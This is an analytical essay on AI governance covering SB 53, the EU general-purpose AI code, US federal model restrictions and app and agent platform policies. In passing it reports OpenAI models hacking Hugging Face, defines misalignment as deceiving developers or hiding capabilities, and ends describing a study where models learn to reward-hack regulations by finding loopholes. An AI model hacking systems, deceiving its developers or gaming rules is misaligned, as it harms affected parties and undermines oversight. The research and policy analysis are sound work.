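The first public dispute over a framework's wording came about a month after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

The framework calls for extra safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. Misalignment is when an AI acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) describes both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

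OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording ambiguous. In OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy and therefore did not need the safeguards. OpenAI was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

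The parties disagreed about whether the framework required one condition or two, and about whether the model had long-range autonomy. Anyone could investigate the first question by reading the framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did so and found no ambiguity. On the second, OpenAI accepted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had used substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Outsiders could say little more about the model's autonomy because OpenAI had most of the evidence.

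OpenAI's reading that the safeguards depend on both conditions may be reasonable, because a model that hacks well but cannot pursue a plan for long may be less able to deceive its developer. But the company wrote the text, decided what it meant, and published its explanation in the same week that it relied on that reading. In ordinary creative compliance, a company fits its conduct to the wording of a rule, but a company that controls the wording can fit it to its conduct instead. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this from an honest clarification.

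A spokesperson for California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such silence is normal, but it means other companies still can't tell from the dispute how the state would read a framework with two plausible meanings.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a product launch. The group exists to find such failures, so its account of the pattern deserves some caution. But its complaint that companies write the standards others use to grade them accurately describes SB 53.

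A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The Preparedness Framework also has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before continuing development. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. The interpretation matters more here because a company could have to stop developing its best model, and the company itself is the first to decide whether it must.

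When a clause in an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts often read it against the insurer, since the insurer wrote it. A state could treat safety frameworks the same way and apply the stricter of two reasonable readings until the company publishes a change. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or amend its framework before the launch. But companies would probably promise less unless the law also set a minimum.

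### California reconsiders

The Hugging Face hack weakened support for leaving so much to the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. A large company can afford an audit that a smaller rival would struggle to pay for, so its support for a stricter law is weak evidence that the law is good.

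The legislature has since passed two laws about auditors. According to Moses (2026), *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, SB 813 creates a voluntary system of approved organisations that assess AI models. If somebody later sues the developer, the court may treat an assessment as relevant but not conclusive, so it works as a weak safe harbour. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires developers to get an audit.

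In November 2026 a report for Governor Newsom recommended that California go much further and set baseline standards for AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under its proposals, independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

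A baseline would pass the test in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, because officials could compare a company's framework with something the company hadn't written. It would also discourage vague promises, since a company could no longer avoid a duty by leaving it out. But the state would have to decide what counts as adequate testing, and Schuett and colleagues thought regulators did not yet know enough to prescribe that. Regulators may have some time to learn. Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028.

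### The European code

The EU chose to have outsiders write down what its broad duties mean. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Thirteen independent experts then led the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, contributed over several drafts. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states endorsed it a few weeks later.

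Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework and sends it to the EU's AI Office. For every model, the developer must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model for these risks and compares the results with criteria it set in advance. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

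Some of the broad duties become specific rules. "Without undue delay" becomes a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to somebody's health. These deadlines leave a developer little to interpret except when it first knew of the incident and how serious it was.

Acceptable risk remains a standard, and the developer still makes the first decision about it. The code requires measurable criteria with a margin for error, but the developer chooses them. Because the code mainly limits how a company decides, a company could follow every step and still set its risk limit too high. Unlike most readers of a Californian framework, however, the AI Office can demand the evidence behind the company's choice and reject that choice.

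### Who signed it

Most of the leading Western developers signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it another way and can expect more questions. The code is close to a safe harbour, although it doesn't guarantee that the AI Office will be satisfied. This is a sensible way to persuade companies to accept detailed measures, but it gives them some bargaining power over the code's text. If the drafters ask for too much, large developers may refuse to sign and accept the risk of relying on the Act's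 broad wording.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge the code by its enforcement. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California, so disputing what a duty means is much riskier in the EU.

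### Has standard-setting passed to the companies?

*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies now write the standards for AI because public bodies have failed to. Its main example is another part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or policing. The Act relied on official technical standards to explain its general requirements, but the bodies responsible missed their August 2025 deadline. Providers had to work out for themselves how accurate a system must be and how closely people must supervise it. When a case reaches court, the providers' documents may be the only detailed account of what the law required.

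The same thing can happen with older laws. American employment law forbids unjustified disparities in hiring, and federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to measure them. Federal agencies wrote those guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, so employers that use AI to choose staff now fill the gaps themselves. In Canada, critics of an AI bill objected that it left its main terms for officials to define later, so nobody could tell what they were being asked to support. The bill died in 2025.

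Developers usually know the most about their own models, and a court may overturn the standards they write. But the people harmed by a bad standard are rarely the ones who wrote it. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* partly blames the lack of a published standard for an acceptable error rate, since such a standard might have forced a correction sooner.

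The charge fits the code for general-purpose AI less well. Independent experts wrote it, and a company cannot drop one of the four risks just to avoid testing for it. Companies had considerable influence, and groups that monitor lobbying complained that the model providers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. But standards negotiated with an industry can still be useful. Australia negotiated its nursing-home standards too, and inspectors applied them consistently.

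The nursing-home inspectors also visited every home and discussed every standard. The AI Office will need to examine developers' risk criteria just as closely, because the code leaves developers the most freedom in setting them. If the office only checks that each report arrived on time, developers will in practice decide how much risk Europeans accept.

### One model at a time

The US federal government had no comparable text to apply in 2026. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for the most capable models. Developers could give officials up to 30 days to assess a new model before sharing it with trusted partners. The models covered would be chosen through a classified process, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

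Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, and they did not return until 1 July.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licence requirement, whatever the order said. The Center is a left-leaning critic of the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026),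 from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had also called the programme a de facto licensing regime in June.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether a developer could still share its models with other governments.

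### Speed and reach

The federal approach was fast. Officials restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the executive order, whereas they had taken 11 months to close the gap in the chip rules that Nvidia used for the A800. They also didn't have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise or crossed a threshold. If a model could help attackers break into power grids, a legislature that needed a year to act would be too slow.

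An official who decides case by case can also act on dangers that no rule lists. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack because of how the law defined its terms, but an official with broad power could have acted on the facts. A secret limit is also harder to design around than a published one, such as the limit Nvidia designed its chips to fall just below.

Companies can still seek an advantage despite the secrecy by trying to influence the officials instead of studying the text. That is harder for outsiders to see than a chip that scores just below a published limit. A developer may also comply with things the law never required. OpenAI delayed its launch after a request, knowing what had just happened to Anthropic.

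Being wrong about what officials want is also expensive. A model that earns $500 million a year would lose about $26 million in sales if it were unavailable for 19 days, as Anthropic's models were. That is 26 times California's maximum fine for one violation, and nobody had to find that the company had done anything wrong. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals.

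### Decisions without reasons

An open standard normally becomes more predictable as people apply it, as with Korobkin's unheated flat. The decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could have worked this way if officials had published their reasons. The next developer would then have learned which abilities worried officials and which safeguards were enough, instead of learning only that the government may object.

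Diver's defence of vague criteria for bank licences is weaker here, because an applicant for a bank licence at least knew that it needed one. In 2026, an order disclaimed licensing, yet officials behaved as though developers needed their approval.

When officials don't explain a decision, it is also hard to tell whether they acted for security reasons or out of a grudge. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the government was already fighting the company in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The Center imagines officials letting one political party use a new model before an election while refusing the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that nobody outside would know if it did. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think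 tank, similarly warns that a regulatory "choke point" will become a tool of political power under any future administration.

Courts protect companies less than they might seem to. Just Security's analysis of the executive order notes that the order cites no statute allowing compulsory licensing, and predicts that judges would block any attempt to impose licensing without one. The Commerce Department avoided that problem by using its existing powers over exports. A request avoids it more completely, because a company that agrees has no order to challenge, and one that depends on official goodwill may not want to refuse.

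One way to avoid giving officials such power is to rely on cooperation. The James Madison Institute proposes that developers agree to give the Commerce Department's testing centre access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. This needs no new law and fits what the leading companies already do. But officials couldn't stop a developer that ignored their warnings, so the agreement doesn't replace an emergency power.

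The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. This would keep most of the speed of executive action. Officials have to act on little evidence in the first few days of an emergency, but after a few weeks they have less excuse for keeping their reasons secret, except for details that would help an attacker.

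Congress could enforce this with a bright-line rule for officials that ends a restriction after 14 days unless they publish a reason for extending it. Under that rule, the restriction on Anthropic's models would have ended on 26 June, five days before it did, or the public would have learned more about why it continued. The rule would also have to cover requests like the one to OpenAI, because officials could otherwise avoid it by asking a company to hold back a model instead of ordering it to.

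## How app and agent platforms write and apply their policies

Companies that run app stores and agent platforms have long had the kind of power that federal officials used on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Apple and Google decide which apps people can get from the App Store and Google Play, and OpenAI and Anthropic let outside developers connect software to ChatGPT and Claude.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on a dollar threshold such as $100 in its rules on payments. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy excludes software that transfers money or carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic permits it in writing. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* let plugins, which are add-ons for ChatGPT, sell physical goods, but users normally have to complete the purchase on the seller's website. Users who buy that way see the price before paying, so a developer gains nothing by splitting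 the payment.

These bans are deliberately over-inclusive, so they also keep out harmless agents, such as the one that reorders dog food. But they cover only what the companies list in their directories, so a developer can still build an agent that makes payments and offer it elsewhere. OpenAI is testing a checkout inside ChatGPT with selected partners, so it will have to decide how users confirm those purchases.

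### Rules and standards in the same document

All four operators mix rules and standards, often within a few lines of each other. Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, as they stood in April 2026, limited an app's name to 30 characters but barred content that was "just plain creepy". Apple described its line on content by quoting a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps to prevent their AI from generating restricted content, such as material that helps people exploit children. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its models, whether or not they list anything in its directory.

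| Operator | Requirement | Form | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A tool's name has at most 64 characters | Rule | Nothing |
| Anthropic | The text a tool uses is "roughly commensurate" with the task | Standard | How much text a task deserves |
| OpenAI | Plugins sell no digital goods, directly or indirectly | Mixture | What counts as selling indirectly |
| Anthropic | A qualified person meaningfully reviews AI recommendations in eleven fields | Mixture | Who is qualified, and whether the review was real |

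The operators mostly use rules for technical details and standards for harm, which is roughly what Diver's analysis would recommend. A reviewer can easily check a character limit, and developers have little reason to get around it. The two entries in the table that mix rules and standards are more interesting, because developers can make money from the parts that require judgment.

OpenAI's ban on selling digital goods became more detailed during 2026. In April, its *Apps SDK* documentation barred plugins (then called apps) from selling subscriptions, credits and other digital products, "directly or indirectly". By October, OpenAI had added a list of what is and isn't allowed. A plugin may now explain that a feature needs a more expensive plan and link to a page that describes the plans, but it may not link to a checkout page or a page that explicitly starts an upgrade.

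A developer could respond by building an information page with a large "Upgrade" button at the top. The plugin would link only to information, and the user would need one more click to pay. The general ban above the list still applies, so OpenAI could treat the page as an indirect sale. The word "indirectly" works much like a small anti-avoidance clause, though that reading might surprise a developer who followed the list carefully.

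Anthropic's review requirement applies when somebody uses its models to give advice or make decisions in fields such as medicine, credit, housing and employment. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, hold a licence if the law requires one, and have the authority to change the recommendation. A clerk who approves 500 recommendations an hour may have that authority but is unlikely to be giving each one a meaningful review.

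The policy makes an exception for some decisions wholly in the person's favour. An insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but Anthropic excludes partial approvals, so paying $9,900 of a $10,000 claim needs a reviewer. The line is clear and sensible, since a customer who is paid in full rarely needs the protection of a review. An insurer could still try to get around it by asking customers to file a separate claim for each damaged item, then paying the cheap claims automatically and letting the expensive ones wait.

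Exceptions also make a policy harder to read. In an earlier update, Anthropic acknowledged that exceptions in its language on law enforcement had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted, and it simplified the wording without changing what the policy allowed. The current policy, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, again lists uses that its section on surveillance and policing does not prohibit, including fraud detection with customers' consent and legal research by police.

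### Clauses against gaming the policy

The three companies whose full developer policies are quoted above also prohibit attempts to get around those policies. Apple threatens to expel developers who "cheat the system", for example by tricking reviewers or manipulating ratings. The same clause appears in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), so Apple has kept it through at least one revision. OpenAI may remove a developer from its programme for misrepresentation, hidden behaviour or "attempts to game the system". Anthropic forbids people from opening several accounts to avoid its safeguards, or using somebody else's account to return after a ban.

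Most of these clauses deal with breaches that somebody has tried to hide through deception or technical tricks. It is less clear whether they cover creative compliance by a developer who hides nothing. OpenAI doesn't define "game the system", and none of the companies offers anything like the British test of whether a reasonable person could defend the arrangement. A developer with an information page and a large button could not tell from the text whether its design counted as gaming the system.

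OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are more precise about protecting its models. They forbid people to use the models or their outputs to train substitutes for OpenAI's own products. Since 20 November, the text has spelled out that this ban covers people who do the work for another company, work through an agent, or only grade training examples for a model that someone else trains. It also covers people who collect outputs during ordinary use and later supply them for training.

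The policy's stated reason for this is safety, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI also has an obvious commercial reason. The clause shows how much anti-avoidance wording an operator will write to protect its own products. The same policy has no comparably detailed wording to protect users from a developer who exploits a gap.

The plugin guidelines have gained some similar wording. The April version did not contain three points that OpenAI had added by October:

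- Encoding or disguising an instruction does not exempt a plugin from the requirements.
- A developer may not use one general-purpose tool to reach operations that reviewers have not seen individually.
- Being able to undo an action does not by itself justify labelling it as harmless.

Each addition rules out an excuse that a developer might offer.

### Fourteen revisions

The changelog for OpenAI's usage policies is an unusually clear record of one operator moving between rules and standards. It has 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026. In the first, OpenAI confirmed that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts, and in the second it added detailed requirements for particular cases. In October 2022 OpenAI moved to an "outcomes-based approach" and let developers launch without waiting for approval. A month later it stopped requiring them to register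 their applications and relied on monitoring instead.

The policies then became more specific again. In 2023 OpenAI added guidance on the industries it considered high-risk, and in October 2025 it replaced its separate product policies with a single set. The newest version has the long clause on training.

At first, OpenAI did nearly the opposite of what Schuett and colleagues recommend. It added detailed rules when it had few developers and could review each application, then loosened its rules as the number of applications grew and it became able to monitor how people used its models. Loosening the rules while monitoring use still fits their advice to pair broad wording with close oversight, though the changelog doesn't record whether the monitoring worked.

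Apple often revises its guidelines too. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes November 2025 changes to the rules on sharing users' data and copying other developers' brands. *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (MacRumors, 2026) covers another revision in June, and a third followed in October. Small developers may struggle to keep up with such frequent changes.

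### What happens when researchers check

In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested how well OpenAI applied its policies to 782 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside creators have adapted with their own instructions. The sample covered romance, cybersecurity and academic work. An automated system sent each GPT prompts designed to draw out forbidden behaviour, and a language model judged the answers. The researchers checked its judgements against a human-labelled set, and the two agreed closely.

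The study found signs of a violation in 58.7% of the GPTs it tested. That rate can't be applied to the whole store, because the study covered three risky categories and used provocative questions. More usefully, it found that most of the problems came from OpenAI's underlying models, not from anything the creators had added. If ordinary ChatGPT will write a student's essay, a GPT built on it for academic work probably will too.

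Few of these violations therefore look like creative compliance. A creator who left the model's behaviour unchanged was not exploiting the policy's wording, and OpenAI could fix the problem only by changing its model. Creators had more room to argue about the romance rule, which at the time banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". A creator could present a flirtatious chatbot as a dating coach and deny that it was dedicated to romance. But a GPT openly offered as a virtual girlfriend clearly broke the rule, and better wording would not have helped a reviewer who missed it.

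An older experiment tested app review more directly. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng and colleagues built and submitted 234 Alexa voice apps, or "skills", that deliberately broke Amazon's policies. The breaches were plain and did not depend on clever readings of the text, yet Amazon eventually certified all 234, after first rejecting some of them.

One weakness was that Amazon relied on what developers declared about their own skills, such as whether a skill collected personal information. OpenAI's plugin guidelines also depend on developers' declarations. A developer must label whether each tool only reads information and whether it might do something destructive, and the labels help determine which safeguards a user sees. A developer who labels a file-deleting tool as read-only breaks the rule, but the rule protects users only if someone checks the label. OpenAI runs automated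 checks on labels and says they don't replace a user's confirmation of irreversible actions.

A second weakness was that Alexa skills ran on developers' own servers, so a developer could change a skill's answers after certification. The same is true of many tools for AI agents. Anthropic partly addresses this by forbidding software in its directory from telling Claude to fetch new behavioural instructions from elsewhere. It also labels some connectors (software that links Claude to outside services) "verified", meaning that it has reviewed them, and others "community", meaning that they passed automated checks without an in-depth review. Both kinds work the same way once a user connects them, so the label protects only users who notice and understand it.

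### Nudify apps

The app stores' trouble with "nudify" apps involves creative compliance, hidden breach and weak review. These apps use AI to make a person in a photograph appear undressed, usually without that person's consent. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, reported finding 47 of them in the App Store and 55 on Google Play. It tested apps with AI-generated pictures of fictional women. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes a second investigation, in April, which found that the App Store's search suggestions and advertisements were also leading users to such apps.

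Google's and Apple's app stores already banned apps for undressing people in images. Google's policy covers any app that uses AI to make images from text or pictures, and it lists sexual deepfakes made without consent as an example of prohibited content. Apple had long prohibited pornographic material. Developers who advertised these apps clearly broke the rules. When a store's own search box suggested such an app, the problem was enforcement, which rewriting the policy could not fix.

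Other developers submitted an ordinary photo editor, waited for approval and then switched on the forbidden feature. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch". These developers can't argue that the app complies, so they depend entirely on the reviewer not seeing the feature. Apple's announcement of its October changes, on a news page headed *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, describes a new guideline against the practice. But the guidelines had already banned hidden features, and Apple presents the new text as a clarification. Its main effect is probably to make clearer that developers can lose both the app and their membership of Apple's developer programme.

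The remaining cases are closer to creative compliance. Suppose an image editor accepts any instruction, and its developer doesn't advertise undressing people but doesn't prevent it either. Apple's older guideline on user-generated content required a way to filter objectionable material "from being posted to the app". The developer could argue that this duty did not apply when a user made a picture and saved it privately, because nothing was posted. The October revision requires developers to proactively prevent intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. MacRumors' *New App Store Rules Target AI Deepfakes and Nudify Apps* (2026) notes that the revision names AI content creation apps and could be aimed at apps like Grok, xAI's chatbot.

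Better wording can help in this last group because it takes away the developer's argument, but its effect depends on whether Apple would remove a powerful company's popular app. Under the revised text, developers who fail to put adequate safeguards in place or to fix violations after a warning "risk" removal, so the decision is still up to Apple.

Apple reports that in the previous year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Review on this scale takes a lot of work, so an operator might prefer rules that its staff can apply quickly. The figures don't measure how many harmful apps got through or how many of the closed accounts belonged to honest developers.

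### When is AI the "primary" function?

Many platform policies depend on a product's main purpose. Anthropic allows design software in its directory to generate images, as long as standalone image generation is not a "primary service". OpenAI rejects plugins that "primarily" serve as unofficial links to another company's service. Google's policy covers chatbots only if chatting with the AI is a "central feature" of the app. These tests are easy to apply to most products, but a dispute over WhatsApp shows that a lot can depend on the hard cases.

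In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced new terms for the WhatsApp service that businesses use to message customers through software. From 15 January 2026, the terms barred AI companies from using it to offer their technology when AI was the "primary" function rather than an incidental one. Meta kept the right to decide "in its sole discretion" whether AI was the primary function. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots from WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained.

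An airline's chatbot that changes bookings is allowed, and ChatGPT is not. Suppose a travel company's assistant plans trips but also translates menus, explains local history and helps users write messages home. If "primary" refers to the company's business, the assistant is a travel service. If it refers to what people use the assistant for, and 60% of their questions have nothing to do with travel, the assistant is a general chatbot. A reviewer could also ask what would remain without the AI. The answer might be nothing, but the same is true of the airline's chatbot, which is allowed.

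A numerical limit would make the test more predictable but easy to defeat. If Meta said that answers to general questions could make up at most half of a service's messages, a chatbot that sent 10,000 of these answers a day could comply by also sending 12,000 delivery notices or weather alerts. The answers would then be about 45% of its traffic, though the chatbot itself would be the same. The open wording prevents this, but it also lets Meta decide which of its competitors' products count as AI.

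"Primary" would be easier to interpret if the rule's purpose were clear. Meta said it built the service for businesses to help their customers, and that general chatbots put an unplanned load on its systems. But a chatbot's main function is a poor proxy for load, because an airline's assistant with a million users sends more messages than a general one with a thousand. A limit on messages, or a charge for each one, would address the load directly. The rule's wording is much better suited to keeping rival assistants away from WhatsApp's users than to reducing load.

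Competition authorities suspected that it had this effect. In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. Brazil's authority intervened in January 2026, and in February the Commission told Meta it intended to order interim measures. The Commission was acting under general competition law, not the Digital Markets Act, which has an anti-circumvention clause.

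The authorities asked whether a company with Meta's position could shut rivals out of WhatsApp, so they did not have to work out what "primary" meant. A clear ban on rival chatbots would have raised the same question. An operator can word a policy precisely, apply it consistently and still use it for a purpose that harms users.

In March Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid for each message, at reported prices of about 5 to 13 cents. At 5 cents, a user who received 20 answers a day would cost the chatbot's provider about €30 a month. Many people pay less than that for an AI assistant subscription, and most users of chatbots with a free tier pay nothing. A high enough charge can therefore keep rivals out as effectively as a ban, without anyone having to decide what a product is mainly for.

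### The operator's advantages

Unlike states, platforms can change a policy quickly, although they don't always do so. OpenAI announced its latest usage policies on 21 October and applied them 30 days later. Apple set no such delay when it published its rules on nudify apps. Anthropic's directory terms let it make changes at any time without notice, and a developer accepts the changes by leaving its software in the directory.

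Operators can also act before anyone proves a violation. If Anthropic suspects that a user has broken its usage policy, it may slow, limit or end that user's access. A regulator would usually need evidence and a hearing to do the same. Unlike a state, a platform often makes the product whose use it regulates. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that companies build their policies into the models themselves, for example by filtering the training data. OpenAI removed some erotic content from GPT-4's training data.

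Platforms' best advantage may be information. Anthropic's terms allow it to collect data on how listed software functions, while California has to wait for a developer to report an incident. A platform considering the $100 line could apply it to last month's purchases, count the extra prompts and look for payments of $99 before anyone had to comply. It could test each patch the same way, which would make Diver's proposed experiments on draft rules much cheaper.

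### Judging competitors

OpenAI, like Meta, competes with the developers it judges. It expects plugins to offer something that isn't already built into its products. Suppose a company sells a plugin that turns meeting notes into a list of tasks. If OpenAI adds the same feature to ChatGPT, the plugin no longer meets the guideline, even though neither the plugin nor the guideline's wording has changed. The guideline has a reasonable purpose, since users gain little from a directory full of duplicates, but OpenAI effectively changes the requirement whenever it releases a product.

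The operator can also discontinue a product developers have built on. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and encouraging their creators to move to plugins. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, creators in the affected business accounts could not make new GPTs after 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date for existing ones is 11 December. Even creators who followed every policy have to rebuild their work in another form.

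Exceptions create a different risk, because they let an operator keep a strict public rule for small developers and a looser private arrangement for large ones. OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its usage policies case by case, after looking at their safeguards and commitments. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with governments, and it can waive its ban on payment software by giving written permission. Exceptions can still be sensible, since a bank with strong controls may deserve more trust than an unknown developer. If the operator published its reasons for each exception, a small developer could at least try to meet the same conditions.

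### What a rejected developer can do

Developers agree to most of this in advance. Anthropic's directory terms allow the company to remove software "at any time for any reason" without liability, and it does not negotiate them for standard listings. A developer who thinks a reviewer has misread the policy can argue, but has no contractual right to stay in the directory.

Accounts on developer forums give some idea of what a dispute is like, though they present only one side and satisfied developers seldom post. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, the maker of an AI photo editor describes a January 2026 notice in which Apple accused the company of repeatedly violating the guidelines "in an attempt to evade the review process". The case was waiting for Apple's App Review Board. An outsider can't tell from the post whether this was evasion or a series of mistakes. An honest developer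 would need to know which submissions Apple objected to, but those details could also help a dishonest one hide the next attempt better.

In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer of a ChatGPT app had waited a long time for a decision and could not work out what was wrong with the app's labels and developer name. Someone on the forum replied that the documentation did not yet fully cover some cases. Few people would suspect this developer of trying to game the rules, so OpenAI would have lost little by giving a clearer explanation.

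OpenAI lets people appeal decisions made under its usage policies and restrictions on custom GPTs. Creators cannot edit or share a restricted GPT while OpenAI considers their appeal. The help page's section on failed appeals mistakenly repeats the text about successful ones, so it doesn't give creators who lose any reasons, next step or deadline.

### Reasons and complaints in the European Union

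European law gives developers more protection. The 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation covers app stores and other services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. An operator's terms must state the grounds on which it may suspend or remove a business, and it must normally give at least 15 days' notice of changes to those terms. When it restricts a business, it must state the specific facts and grounds for its decision. It must usually give 30 days' notice before it ends its whole service to a business.

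All but the smaller operators must also run a free internal complaints system and name mediators to help settle disputes. The regulation protects only businesses established in the EU that sell to consumers there, so an American developer with European customers cannot rely on it. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, partly because newer laws overlap with it.

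One of those is the Digital Services Act, which requires a platform to give reasons when it removes or restricts a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. Except on small platforms, the person who posted it then has at least six months to complain for free, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. A developer who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding.

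These duties are especially useful for open standards. A developer can usually see why a reviewer rejected a 65-character name, but it cannot learn what "roughly commensurate" means unless someone explains the decision.

The 2019 regulation also lets an operator remove a business without the usual 30 days' notice or a statement of reasons if it can show that the business has repeatedly broken the operator's terms. That seems fair when a developer keeps resubmitting a nudify app in disguise. But the operator makes the first decision about what counts as a repeated violation, and a developer who has misunderstood the same vague clause three times may look much the same as one who has evaded it three times.

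It is still unclear how far these laws protect agent developers. A directory of shopping plugins is much like an app store, because businesses use it to reach consumers under the operator's terms. A connector that lets a company's own employees search its files is harder to fit into a law about selling to consumers. If the 2019 regulation applies to Anthropic's directory, Anthropic would find it hard to hold a European developer to the directory's terms on removal for any reason and changes without notice, though a California developer with the same software would still have to accept them.

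## Does AI favour those who find loopholes or those who close them?

Finding a gap in a policy in order to get around it takes time or an expensive lawyer, and AI makes the search faster and cheaper. AI could also help drafters find gaps before they publish, and help reviewers apply an open standard to far more cases than people can read. Research on these uses is new, and most of it tests AI either for finding loopholes or for closing them, but not both together.

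### Rewarding a model inside a set of rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score points in simulated settings governed by regulations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way often learn to score well without doing what their developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues suspected that regulations would lead to the same behaviour because, like training rewards, they define measurable results precisely but their purpose only in part.

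The study has 72 settings. For the 32 historical ones, the researchers took real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading and bankruptcy, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and tested whether the model found those loopholes again. Another 20 are synthetic. An AI model wrote them with planted loopholes, and people checked them. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic settings, set in invented worlds such as a magical academy.

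The model reads the regulation and the scoring system, then writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, simulates what happens next. It translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from a description the first model cannot see, and calculates a score.

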